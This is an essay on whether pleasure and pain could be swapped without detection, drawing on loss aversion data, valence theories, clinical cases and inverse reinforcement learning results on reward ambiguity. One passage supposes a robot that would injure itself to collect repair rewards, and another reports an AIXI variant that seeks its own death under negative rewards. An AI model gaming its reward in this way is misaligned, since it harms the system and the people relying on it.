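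Physicalists could instead say that pain is bad only because of its effects. Whatever feeling went with avoidance would then be the bad one, which would guarantee harmony. In reply, Cutter and Crummett describe a disembodied mind, unconnected to any behaviour, whose experience is exactly like that of someone being tortured. They think this experience is self-evidently bad. As in Twin Bob's case, the feeling of suffering is present without the usual dispositions. If the badness of pain depends on those dispositions, the disembodied mind is no worse off for feeling tortured. But if the feeling alone makes pain bad, Ian's meals are as bad for him as they feel, and physicalists must show that a creature with our functional organisation couldn't feel that way.

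## Are pleasure and pain too unlike to be exchanged unnoticed?

Hardin tried to rule out inverted colours by finding irregularities that a swap would disturb. Pleasure and pain seem to offer an obvious one, since people pursue what feels good and avoid what feels bad. Suppose each of a person's experiences has a pleasantness score from −10 (agony) to 10 (bliss). Reversing every sign preserves the size of the differences between experiences, just as exchanging black and white does among evenly arranged greys, so similarity judgments alone would not expose the exchange. But people also choose the experience with the higher score, and the reversal would reverse all those choices. A finite list of experiences ranked by preference, without ties, has no symmetry, because any rearrangement puts at least one pair in the wrong order.

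*A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* (2020) describes this asymmetry in a child's behaviour. A hungry baby soon learns that milk reduces its pain, but a child generally won't look for pain to counterbalance pleasure unless somebody teaches her to avoid pleasure.

According to Carruthers, the appraisal that makes a bear frightening triggers both the urge to run and the unpleasantness of fear, and neither causes the other. The unpleasantness mainly affects how the person weighs options and learns from what happened. So the asymmetry between pleasure and pain lies in choice and learning, and a flinch is poor evidence of how a burn feels.

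Palmer made the blue-yellow swap harder to detect by exchanging black and white as well. Someone who thinks pleasure and pain are symmetrical could try exchanging pursuit and avoidance along with the feelings. This fails for a whole animal, because moving towards a fire has different results from moving away. The systems for pleasure and pain might still be mirror images inside the brain, differing only in their connections to the muscles, but finding out would require measurement.

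### Do losses weigh more than gains?

Economists have studied one possible asymmetry in detail. Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. In the usual model, the value of an amount of money x is

v(x) = xᵖ for a gain, and v(x) = −λ(−x)ᵖ for a loss.

The exponent p describes how value grows with the amount, and λ is the loss aversion coefficient. If p is 1 and λ is 2, a person turns down a coin toss that could win $15 or lose $10, because 15 is less than 2 × 10.

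The wider swap exchanges gains with losses and also reverses the sign of every value, which turns v(x) into −v(−x). This gives λxᵖ for a gain and −(−x)ᵖ for a loss. Dividing both by λ changes no choices and gives the original formula with 1/λ in place of λ. The swap therefore goes unnoticed only if λ is 1.

Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, report two lower estimates, one from a meta-analysis by Walasek, Mullett and Stewart and one from Yechiam and Zeif's re-analysis of the data Brown and colleagues used. The re-analysis found no significant loss aversion in lotteries with gains and losses of equal size and no ordering.

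Loss aversion may also depend on the size of the stakes. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in an atlas of replications, cites five studies with 2,001 participants that presented gains and losses symmetrically in random order. These studies found no loss aversion for small amounts, but *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* reports significant loss aversion at both small and high stakes.

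| Estimate | Coefficient λ | Coefficient after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 1.955 | 0.51 |
| Walasek, Mullett and Stewart | 1.31 | 0.76 |
| *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* | 1.25 to 1.45 | 0.69 to 0.80 |
| Yechiam and Zeif | 1.07 | 0.93 |

Even if average loss aversion were high, an inverted person would not stand out if ordinary people varied widely. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) measured individual attitudes in three representative surveys of Americans, with 3,000 participants in all and real money at stake. About half were loss tolerant (λ below 1). In one survey of 1,000 people, 60 per cent accepted an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, which requires a λ below 10/12, or about 0.83, if p is 1. Only 28 per cent of 437 students accepted a similar offer, which suggests that earlier research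 exaggerated loss aversion partly by relying on students. Only 39 per cent of the Americans preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a certain $5.90, so they weren't simply fond of gambling.

These experiments measure choices about money, so a coefficient above 1 is weak evidence about how gains and losses feel. Someone might turn down a bet because a loss would hurt more than a gain would please, or out of habit or caution. Reading a description of the asymmetry can also be enough to produce it in choices. When Yechiam and Tarabeih asked ChatGPT-4o to accept or reject lotteries using only the abstract of a scientific paper, its coefficient was about 1.79 after the abstract by Brown and colleagues and 1.04 after the one by Yechiam and Zeif.

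### Strength, duration and adaptation

Negativity bias is the broader idea that bad things affect people more strongly than good things of the same size. Gains and losses of money are easy to match in size, but a stubbed toe and a bar of chocolate have no common unit. If the toe hurts more than the chocolate pleases, the reason might be the choice of examples rather than a general difference between pain and pleasure.

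Balduzzi (2026), in *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale*, offers a mathematical explanation of the bias. Balduzzi proposes that a creature feels good when its internal signals register that it is moving away from death, and bad when they register that it is moving towards it. The distance from death is the logarithm of how responsive the creature is, meaning how much its actions change when its internal settings change. Suppose, to simplify, that responsiveness is proportional to an energy reserve and that the internal signals track the reserve accurately. Starting with 10 units, gaining 5 and losing 5 give

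log(15/10) ≈ 0.41 and log(5/10) ≈ −0.69.

The loss is felt about 1.7 times as strongly as the gain. With a reserve of only 6 units, the loss would be felt about three times as strongly as the gain.

But doubling the reserve and halving it give equal and opposite values, 0.69 and −0.69. The bias in this example depends on measuring the stimulus in units of energy rather than proportions. The bias is in the relation between stimulus and feeling, so the feelings themselves could still be mirror images. Similarly, the lopsided regions in Koenderink's map of colours depended partly on the units of the display.

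Duration also complicates comparisons of pleasure and pain. On Balduzzi's definition, a creature whose condition holds steady feels neither good nor bad, however close to death it is. A toothache that stays equally strong all day and a lasting contentment therefore both need further explanation.

Bad experiences can have lasting effects on learning. Carruthers describes a person who wakes up vomiting after a chicken salad and may be unable to bear the thought of chicken for weeks. It is hard to think of a single good meal that makes a food irresistible for as long. But sickness is a much bigger event than a good meal, and this asymmetry concerns what people learn about a stimulus, not how strongly they felt at the time. Unpleasant reactions can also fade with repetition, as when a doctor stops being disgusted by injuries.

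Pain and pleasure also change each other. *Pain, Pleasure, and Unpleasure* (Bain and Brady, 2014) discusses an experiment in which people with their hands in freezing water found tastes more pleasurable and were better at telling similar flavours apart. If pleasure and pain were exact mirror images, pleasures would make pains worse. Unlike in the experiments on money, the researchers asked people what they felt.

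Relief is another example. On one account, the brain counters an unpleasant process with an opposing pleasant one, which produces pleasure when the pain stops suddenly. The process would be symmetrical if a pleasure that stopped suddenly always left an equal displeasure. Evidence that relief is pleasant does not show whether it does.

### Liking, wanting and aversion in the brain

Carruthers reports that largely separate brain networks handle positive and negative valence. Positive valence involves the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, and parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes. Negative valence mostly involves the amygdala, the anterior insula and other parts of the orbitofrontal cortex. But in earlier work, Carruthers argued that all valenced experiences share a network that includes the anterior insula and the striatum. He also pointed out that the painkiller paracetamol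 dulls both pleasantness and unpleasantness.

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues divide reward into liking, which is the pleasure itself, wanting, which is the motivation to get something, and learning. Wanting depends heavily on dopamine, while liking depends on opioids and related chemicals in small brain regions called hedonic hotspots. Researchers can separate the two, so that an animal works for something without enjoying it, or the reverse. Some hotspots can also produce aversion when the animal feels threatened or has eaten its fill, so a brain region doesn't always have a fixed valence.

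The systems for pleasure and pain could do mirror-image jobs on opposite sides of the brain, so being in separate places would not make them functionally different. The sensors are better evidence of an asymmetry. The skin has receptors that respond to damage and reliably cause pain when activated, but no known receptors reliably cause pleasure in the same way. This difference is in how stimuli reach the two systems, and it does not show whether the feelings those systems produce are mirror images.

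### One scale or two?

How pleasure and pain could be exchanged depends on whether they are opposite ends of one scale. Moen (2012) argues in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* that they are, using the philosopher Shelly Kagan's comparison of pleasure to loudness. A symphony, rain and birdsong sound different, but each can be louder or softer. Similarly, the taste of ice cream and the excitement of a detective story can both be pleasant, and a headache and a burn can both be unpleasant, without having any other quality in common. People also seem to move along a continuum from pleasure to pain, as when someone enjoys the first four slices of bread, is indifferent to the next two and suffers from the seventh.

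Carruthers prefers to speak of a common scale rather than one dimension with a midpoint. People can weigh a pleasure against a pain, but he thinks the brain represents the two as separate magnitudes. Let p be the amount of pleasantness and n the amount of unpleasantness. If there is only one dimension, a person's overall state is the single number p − n, and exchanging pleasure and pain reverses its sign. If there are two dimensions, the exchange turns (p, n) into (n, p).

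| What the person is doing | One number | Two numbers | Two numbers after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at a blank wall | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Eating chocolate | 4 | (4, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Being pinched | −4 | (0, 4) | (4, 0) |
| Eating chocolate while being pinched | 0 | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |

The last row seems to favour two dimensions, because a mixed feeling isn't the same as no feeling. Moen answers that the person has two experiences at once, each with its own place on the scale. A single experience that was both pleasant and unpleasant would be harder to explain. Bain and Brady ask whether pleasantness and unpleasantness exclude each other, as being red all over excludes being green all over, or can combine, as being red and being a cube can.

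The number of dimensions doesn't matter much for the exchange. Both versions can be perfectly symmetrical in similarity, and a mixed feeling keeps its place in the second. An exchange would disturb felt similarity only if the two sides differed in some further way, such as in their maximum strengths. Where the zero point lies is a separate question from which side is pleasure and which is pain.

Moen's view also leaves room for a more limited exchange, in which a sensation stays the same but its pleasantness changes. The philosopher C. D. Broad asked whether there could be minds with sensations exactly like our toothaches, except that they were pleasant. Karl Duncker thought any kind of experience could be pleasant, while Moen doubts that the feeling of being burned ever could be. Coffee may be a mild example, if it tastes the same to children and adults but only adults like it. These cases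 don't require functional duplicates, since people who differ in what they find pleasant will typically choose differently.

### Does unpleasantness describe or command?

Some theories would rule out the exchange by making valence depend on what it does. Carruthers thinks valence represents things as good or bad. This doesn't require a concept of goodness, just as a rough impression that there are more dots on one side doesn't require a concept of number. The brain's appraisals respond to things that natural selection has made rewarding or punishing, such as food for a hungry animal or damage to its tissues, and to things associated with them. The resulting signals guide decisions and learning because they carry this information, and on the theories of representation that Carruthers accepts, this makes them represent value.

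In *Beyond good and bad*, Barlassina (2020) defends an alternative called reflexive imperativism, which he developed with Max Khan Hayward. On this theory, an unpleasant experience has the content "Get less of me!" and a pleasant one "Get more of me!", where "me" means experiences of that type.

Barlassina supports the theory with cases in which how good or bad something seems to a person doesn't match how good or bad the person feels. A patient sees in the mirror that his dentist has left his mouth in a bad state, but he is so heavily drugged that the sight isn't unpleasant. A general and a saint are both proud of saving a village and see their own actions as good. The general enjoys his pride, but the saint, who believes in humility, finds hers unpleasant. Someone else wakes up miserable without being miserable about anything.

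Carruthers replies that each case involves more than one evaluation. The drugged patient judges that his mouth is damaged but lacks the more basic impression of badness. The saint sees her deeds as good but her pride in them as bad. To a depressed person, nothing seems good, and that itself seems bad. Barlassina objects that the saint should then have mixed feelings, whereas she feels no pleasure at all. Carruthers's replies make his theory flexible enough to fit the cases but also harder to test.

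The command theory also has difficulties. Carruthers points out that people stare at a gruesome accident, even though the command "Get less of me!" should make them look away. He adds that signals of valence mostly appear outside the brain regions that plan actions, though one would expect to find commands in those regions. Barlassina, in *Valence*, admits that he doesn't know why evolution gave us such commands, when direct urges to eat or flee would seem to be enough.

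On Carruthers's theory, Inverted Ian's state after a stabbing represents something bad and is unpleasant if it carries information about damage and his brain uses it to avoid damage. On Barlassina's theory, the exchange would replace the command "less" with "more", so Ian could behave normally only if his decision-making system did the opposite of every command. But a signal that always leads a creature to get less of something is hard to interpret as a command to get more of it. If use determines the content of a command, Ian's state is unpleasant on this theory too.

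An attempt to define commands mathematically shows that whether a signal is a command depends heavily on how it is used. *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (2024) describes Martínez and Klein's proposal that a signal works as a command if it carries more information about behaviour than about the world. In their example, the best action depends on which of three states the world is in and on whether there is inflammation.

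| State | Signal and action without inflammation | Signal and action with inflammation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |

Signal 2 always leads to action 2, but it could mean state 1 without inflammation or state 2 with it. If all six cases are equally likely, the signal carries about 1.92 bits of information about the action and only 0.92 about the state. (Counting inflammation as part of the state would make the two figures equal.) These amounts may show that a signal is a command. But renaming the signals and actions doesn't change the amounts, so we need to know what the actions do to tell whether the signal commands more or less of something.

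Both theories also leave a gap between content and feeling. Carruthers argues that valence can be unconscious and that even snails probably have it. So we can ask why representing damage as bad should feel unpleasant when it becomes conscious, and a defender of Ian will say that it might not have felt that way. Excluding Ian requires the claim that the content determines how the experience feels. Barlassina and Carruthers both make that claim, but arguing about which content is right doesn't establish it.

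### Pain that doesn't hurt and pain that people enjoy

An ordinary burn combines a sensation in the skin, an unpleasant feeling and an attempt to get away. People with pain asymbolia have only the sensation, as Mørch's view had to allow. Bain and Brady explain that these patients don't grimace or pull away when someone pinches or pricks them, and sometimes smile. But they still describe what they feel as pain, unlike people who are born unable to feel pain. Whether their experience counts as "pain" may depend on how we choose to use the word, not on anything we could discover.

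Something close to the opposite can also happen. Carruthers discusses a man whose stroke had damaged the brain areas that process touch from his left arm. When doctors applied a laser to his left hand, he reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling "somewhere between fingertip and shoulder" and wanted to avoid it. But he rejected every word they offered for it, including "hot", "burning" and "slight pain".

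Unpleasantness can also occur without visible avoidance. Balduzzi cites surgical patients who were paralysed by muscle-blocking drugs but remained aware and suffered acutely. They would have escaped if they could, so their case is evidence against simple behaviourism but not against functionalism.

Some people seem to seek unpleasant sensations, as when they order a curry so spicy it hurts to eat or ask to be whipped during sex. One explanation is that the unpleasantness is a means to some other pleasure. For example, the whipping might help someone believe in a fantasy of submission. Bain and Brady object that this doesn't explain the curry, or why the pleasure seems to be in the sensation itself. Pain can also release the body's own opioids and make other sensations more intense, which may account for some of the enjoyment. In all of these explanations, as in Mørch's, pleasure still attracts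 people.

| Case | Bodily sensation | Feeling | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain asymbolia | Present | Not unpleasant | No avoidance |
| Stroke patient | Vague, not recognisable as pain | Unpleasant | Avoidance |
| Paralysed but aware patient | Present | Unpleasant | No movement possible |
| Painfully hot curry | Present | Unpleasant and pleasant | Pursuit |
| Rats with amygdala damage tasting salt | Present | Apparently pleasant | Avoidance |

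Rats with damage to part of the amygdala come closest to Ian. Barlassina cites one experiment in which such rats kept the facial expressions that suggest they enjoy salt, and another in which such rats rejected all but very weak salt solutions. If the expressions are reliable, these animals avoid something that feels good. Barlassina suggests that the damage makes the decision-making system refuse salt regardless of what the experience commands.

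But the rats' condition affects only one kind of food, and their facial expressions reveal it. Ian's facial expressions and everything he said would match his behaviour. Asymbolia removes unpleasantness without replacing it with pleasure, and any doctor can detect it with a pinprick. All these people and animals differ functionally from their healthy counterparts, so a functionalist can explain every case. The cases do show that a sensation doesn't determine its own valence, and that valence can become disconnected from a particular action.

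### Which role hurts?

If no rearrangement of a person's states can exchange pursuit with avoidance, we can always tell the two roles apart. But we can't infer from this which of them feels bad, since Ian's states have exactly the same roles as ours.

The argument from asymmetry about colour dealt with this problem by assuming that felt differences mirror functional ones, but that assumption helps less here. In the example below, a burn, an itch, a snack and a feast have functional values of −10, −2, 1 and 6. The first column of feelings lists ours, the second reverses the order of the same four feelings, and the third reverses their signs.

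| Event | Ordinary feeling | Same feelings in reverse order | Signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn | −10 | 6 | 10 |
| Itch | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Snack | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Feast | 6 | −10 | −6 |
| Differences between neighbours | 8, 3, 5 | 5, 3, 8 | 8, 3, 5 |

If the strongest pains are stronger than the strongest pleasures, mirroring rules out the second column, where the differences come in the wrong order, but allows the third. With colours, a duplicate who escaped the argument this way needed a whole set of colours unknown to us. Here the duplicate needs only a stronger pleasure than ours and some moderate pains, which are much easier to imagine. So even a large and well-measured negativity bias would not rule out Ian.

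Something else has to connect feelings to roles, and there are three main candidates. One is functionalism. A functionalist can say that a state is unpleasant because it plays the avoidance role. Functionalists also need the asymmetry between the roles, because if the two were exactly alike, they couldn't tell which one was pain. Once the roles differ, they can match each feeling to its role without evidence from loss aversion or brain scans.

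If pain repels by the way it feels, as Mørch holds, then pain and avoidance are intrinsically connected. The feel of agony does seem better suited to avoidance than to pursuit, whereas the look of red does not seem better suited to tomatoes than to grass. The case against exchange is therefore stronger than it is for red and green, which helps to explain why Kent finds symmetry even less plausible for pleasure and pain than for colours. But Moen holds that pleasure and desire are conceptually independent, and the gap between trying and doing remains.

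The third candidate is a law of nature. Balduzzi's hypothesis can be read as one, since it says that a creature feels movement towards death as bad. He chooses that direction because such movement is worse for the creature. A defender of Ian can accept that the movement is bad for the creature and still ask why it should feel bad. We can adapt Chalmers's switch to support a law. If two functional duplicates could differ as Ian and we do, flipping a switch in someone's head could turn delight into agony and back without the person noticing. This is even harder to believe than an apple changing from red to blue unnoticed.

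The switch shows at most that functional duplicates in the same world feel the same. An outsider could not learn from it whether they all enjoyed their dinners or all suffered through them. People who have burned themselves know from their own case which state hurts and what it makes them do. If Chalmers's law holds, they can conclude that the same state hurts in their functional duplicates. To draw a conclusion about a creature with a different functional organisation, they would also need to know which features of their own organisation the law depends on.

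## Do an agent's choices fix which of its states are good for it?

We can watch what a creature chooses even if we don't know which of its features make its states pleasant. If it keeps returning to a state, that state is presumably good for it. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, apply this idea by recording an agent's behaviour and looking for a reward function that explains it. A reward function gives a number to each step the agent takes, and the agent is assumed to seek a high total. Economists similarly infer people's preferences from their purchases. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and note that, in both, many reward functions explain the same behaviour. A state can be good for the agent according to one of these functions and bad according to another.

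### Reversing every sign

To infer an agent's rewards from its actions, an observer needs some idea of how rewards lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link a planner. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, a rule for what to do in each state, so p(R) = π. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy and has to work out both the planner and the rewards.

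Every planner p has a reversed planner −p, which treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. That is, (−p)(R) = p(−R). If the rewards are reversed as well, the two changes cancel out:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

For example, an agent that can go left or right might get a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right.

| Planner | Reward for left | Reward for right | What the agent does |
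|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 | 0 | Goes left |
| Minimiser | −1 | 0 | Goes left |
| Maximiser | −1 | 0 | Goes right |
| Always goes left, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Goes left |

The maximiser that likes going left and the minimiser that dislikes it behave identically, although the minimiser always gets the worst result available. Watching for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every state. Any reward function fits any policy, since the planner might ignore rewards.

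The difference matters to someone who wants to help the agent, because they should send a maximiser left and a minimiser right. If they can't tell which one the agent is, they can toss a coin. The agent then loses half a point on average in either case, and no other choice has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result of this kind by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which says that whatever a helper does, the loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss possible.

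### Why simplicity doesn't settle the sign

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by picking the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. A program that outputs p and R needs only a short extra instruction to output −p and −R instead. If that instruction has length c, then

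K(−p, −R) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

Negating both again restores the original pair, so K(p, R) ≤ K(−p, −R) + c as well. The two programs differ in length by at most c, and c is tiny compared with the length of any program that describes a person's goals and biases.

Some absurd explanations are also nearly as simple as possible. Any program that outputs a fitting pair (p, R) can be extended to apply p to R, which gives the policy, and then build a new pair from that policy. One such pair has a planner that follows the policy and a reward function that is always zero. Another has a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward, and a reward function that gives 1 for doing whatever the policy prescribes. Each of these pairs takes only a few more instructions to produce than the simplest explanation.

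Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any realistic account of a person is much more complex than these absurd pairs. It would have to specify the strength of every bias, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But a person's real goals and biases might be the shortest way to generate their behaviour, in which case the absurd pairs would be slightly longer. The argument about reversed signs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

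A small difference in length could still matter. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, an explanation ten bits longer is 1,024 times less likely. But the programming language determines which sign needs the longer program. Engineers often describe a task by a quantity to minimise, and in a language designed for them the minimiser might be the shorter program. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could invent a language in which the right answer has the shortest code. However, that person would already need to know the answer to choose that language.

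Physicists can tolerate this kind of ambiguity because, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, if two theories always make the same predictions, either will do for making them. But a helper who acts on reversed preferences harms the agent, even though those preferences predict its behaviour perfectly.

### Assuming that agents are roughly rational

The obvious way to break the tie is to assume that agents usually get more, rather than less, of what is good for them, which rules out the minimiser. Armstrong and Mindermann call such claims normative assumptions and argue that nobody can learn them from behaviour alone.

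Standard models build the assumption in. For instance, a noisily rational agent usually picks the better option but sometimes slips:

P(left) = exp(βR(left)) / [exp(βR(left)) + exp(βR(right))].

With β = 1 and rewards of 1 for going left and 0 for going right, an agent goes left 73 per cent of the time. It does the same with β = −1 and rewards of −1 for left and 0 for right. Researchers exclude the second case by requiring β to be positive, so the sign of the rewards comes from the model rather than the data.

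Whether this assumption is justified depends on what "reward" means. If it means whatever the agent's choices tend to maximise, the assumption is true by definition, and a minimiser of R is a maximiser of −R. If it means what is good for the agent, the assumption could be false, and would be false of Inverted Ian if he were possible. What people say about their likes and dislikes doesn't remove the doubt, because Ian would also say he liked his dinner.

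We have better reason to assume that people are rational than that agents in general are. People know from their own experience that they mostly seek what feels good, and they often agree about one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this agreement that people share normative assumptions, but shared assumptions could still be wrong. A perfect minimiser would also be an odd kind of failure, because it has to work out the consequences of its actions as accurately as a maximiser does. Someone who is tired or forgetful misses the worst outcomes as well as the best.

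Even if we correctly assume that an agent is roughly rational, we can't always tell from its choices what it wants. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a full house, which only one possible hand can beat. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, so they will compare hands, and the better one wins the money. She might want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, and think, based on his confidence, that he has the one hand that beats hers. Calling is rational in both cases, even though the two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation.

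We could tell which she wants if we could see how she thinks. One version of Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. But Armstrong and Mindermann warn that reading a program this way works only if its variables mean what their names suggest. In practice we could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, though we would also need assumptions about people to interpret it.

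Models of rationality can also be wrong in less dramatic ways. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that most researchers assume people discount the future at a constant rate, although behavioural evidence suggests otherwise. They cite experiments in which the wrong model of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred rewards.

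### Moving the zero

According to *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022), someone who knew how a person behaves and how that person is irrational could deduce the person's preferences. They may be able to deduce which options the person prefers, but not the person's reward function. Even if we know that an agent is a perfect maximiser, its choices may not reveal where the zero of its reward function lies.

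Suppose that a task never ends and that the agent discounts future rewards by 0.9 per step, so that a reward counts for 0.9 of its size one step later, 0.81 after two steps, and so on. Adding k to every reward changes the value of every policy by

k(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = k / (1 − 0.9) = 10k.

Subtracting 5 from the reward at each step therefore lowers every policy's value by 50, so the best policy remains the best. In *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Daswani and Leike (2015) describe the original and modified problems as in a sense isomorphic, and conclude that an agent's happiness can't be the reward it receives.

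An option to end the task changes this, as in the following example, where leaving brings no further rewards.

| Option | Reward per step | Value | Value after subtracting 5 per step | Value if leaving also costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy routine | 2 | 20 | −30 | −30 |
| Lazy routine | 1 | 10 | −40 | −40 |
| Leaving | None | 0 | 0 | −50 |

The busy routine is better than the lazy one by 10, with or without a penalty of 5 per step. But the agent stays under the original rewards and leaves when the penalty is added.

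Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a similar result for a version of AIXI that already knows how its environment works. They allow the probabilities in its model to add up to less than 1, and interpret the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies and receives no more inputs. Such an agent acts as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0. It avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative and some alternative has positive value, but it seeks death if its rewards are all negative. Shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 is therefore enough to make the agent seek death.

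The option to leave only partly determines where zero lies. In the last column of the table, the agent stays even though each step of the busy routine brings −3, because leaving would be worse. An observer who sees it stay can't tell this case from the original one, and can infer only that staying is better than leaving, not that either is good. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, adds that an agent can't learn the value of death from experience, so its behaviour depends on whatever value it started with. He also doubts that the line between pleasure and pain could depend on being able to die early, since he would still feel both if he knew exactly when he would die.

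### Schubert's objection

Tomasik discusses a program that balances a pole. It gets a reward of 0 at each step while the pole stays up and −1 when it falls. If the program runs for a fixed number of steps, adding 2 to every reward makes them all positive without changing what the program does. It seems doubtful that this would turn a suffering program into a happy one.

The computer scientist Lenhart Schubert objects that a robot whose rewards were shifted upward would still yell for help when injured, so "the pain would not have been banished after all". This is another reason to doubt that a reward's minus sign can make it feel bad. But Schubert infers the robot's feelings from its behaviour, which a believer in valence inversion would dispute. His objection also doesn't apply if the robot can switch itself off, because the shift might then change its behaviour.

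Tomasik finds it more plausible that bad experiences are those an agent tries to escape and to have less often. If repairing an injury were rewarding, for example, a robot would injure itself to be repaired. But seeking one thing is often the same as avoiding another, and nobody can say whether the pole-balancing program is seeking a balanced pole or avoiding a fallen one. In animals, the brain might distinguish the two. Tomasik cites a model in which dopamine signals outcomes that are better than expected and serotonin signals those that are worse. The model has separate signals because neurons can't fire at a negative rate.

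Daswani and Leike define happiness as the temporal difference error, the learning signal that Berg's theory resembles, so happiness is zero when things go as the agent expects. If the agent on the busy routine receives 3 instead of the expected 2, the error is 3 + 0.9 × 20 − 20 = 1. If we subtract 5 from every reward and let the agent adjust its expectations, the error is still −2 + 0.9 × (−30) + 30 = 1.

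The shift doesn't change this zero, but oddly, an agent that fully understands its environment has an average happiness of zero, whether its life is delightful or dreadful. The evidence for the definition is also weak. In data from a smartphone game with 18,420 players, happiness under this definition had an average correlation of 0.56 with reported happiness, slightly below the 0.59 for total reward. Daswani and Leike call their analysis inconclusive. Reversing every reward would also reverse the error, so the definition doesn't help determine the sign.

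### Rewards that behaviour can't tell apart

Subtracting a constant is a special case of potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 never changes the best policy. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replaces the reward for a step from s to s′ with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount. The agent receives a payment when it enters a state and has to pay it back when it leaves. If every potential is 50 and γ is 0.9, each reward changes by 45 − 50 = −5. In an endless task, the value of being in a state falls by exactly its potential.

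Potentials that vary from state to state can make a good state look bad. Suppose an agent can stay in one of two rooms or move between them. Its reward is 1 for each step that ends in the garden room and 0 for each step that ends in the cellar. Giving the garden room a potential of 20 and the cellar 0 produces the following rewards.

| Step | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
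| Stay in the cellar | 0 | 0 |
| Move to the garden room | 1 | 19 |
| Stay in the garden room | 1 | −1 |
| Move to the cellar | 0 | −20 |

With either set of rewards, the best plan is to go to the garden room and stay there. One agent gains a point at every step, while the other loses a point at every step but would lose more by leaving. Both are perfect maximisers, so we can't tell whether the garden room is good for an agent just by assuming that the agent is rational.

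In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what several kinds of evidence leave undetermined about an agent's reward function. They assume unlimited data and a correct model of how the agent chooses.

| Evidence | Changes to the rewards that it can't detect |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions best |
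| How often a noisily rational agent takes each action | Potential shaping, and redistribution among chance outcomes |
| Preferences between gambles on whole courses of events | Multiplying every reward by a positive number, shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and changes to steps that can't be reached |
| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of events, including empty ones | Changes to impossible steps only |

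Redistribution means changing the rewards for an action's possible outcomes while keeping their average the same. If an action leads to sun or rain with equal probability, rewards of 1 for each have the same average as −3 for sun and 5 for rain. The agent behaves the same way with either set of rewards as long as the odds don't change. But if sun becomes 90 per cent likely, the average stays at 1 for the first set and falls to −2.2 for the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function learned in one environment can therefore be almost completely wrong in another.

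Noisy comparisons fix the zero point because people can compare an event with nothing happening. With β = 1, someone offered that choice would pick an event worth −5 under 1 per cent of the time, and an event worth 0 half the time. But this treats nothing happening as neutral, as the models with an exit usually do, and it works only if the assumed pattern of mistakes is right.

Later papers refine these results without removing the ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) confirms that an expert's behaviour does not determine the potentials of states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that rewards for zero-probability events are also undetermined. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that noisy choices depend only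 on differences between the values of the available actions. Researchers can still pick a single reward function by convention.

One such convention sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of that action's probability. The agent that goes left 73 per cent of the time then gets −0.31 for left and −1.31 for right. The difference is still 1, but both rewards are now negative. This is because the logarithm of a probability below 1 is always negative, and it doesn't mean that the agent dislikes both directions.

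### From reward to feeling

For many purposes the ambiguity doesn't matter. Rawat and Rust describe a project that inferred drivers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. A route planner can use any reward function that correctly ranks the roads people prefer. Reward, like utility, is a term in a model and need not be felt valence, so a negative reward for a hill doesn't mean that driving up it is painful. Daswani and Leike, who equate reward with pleasure, explicitly set aside whether their agents feel anything.

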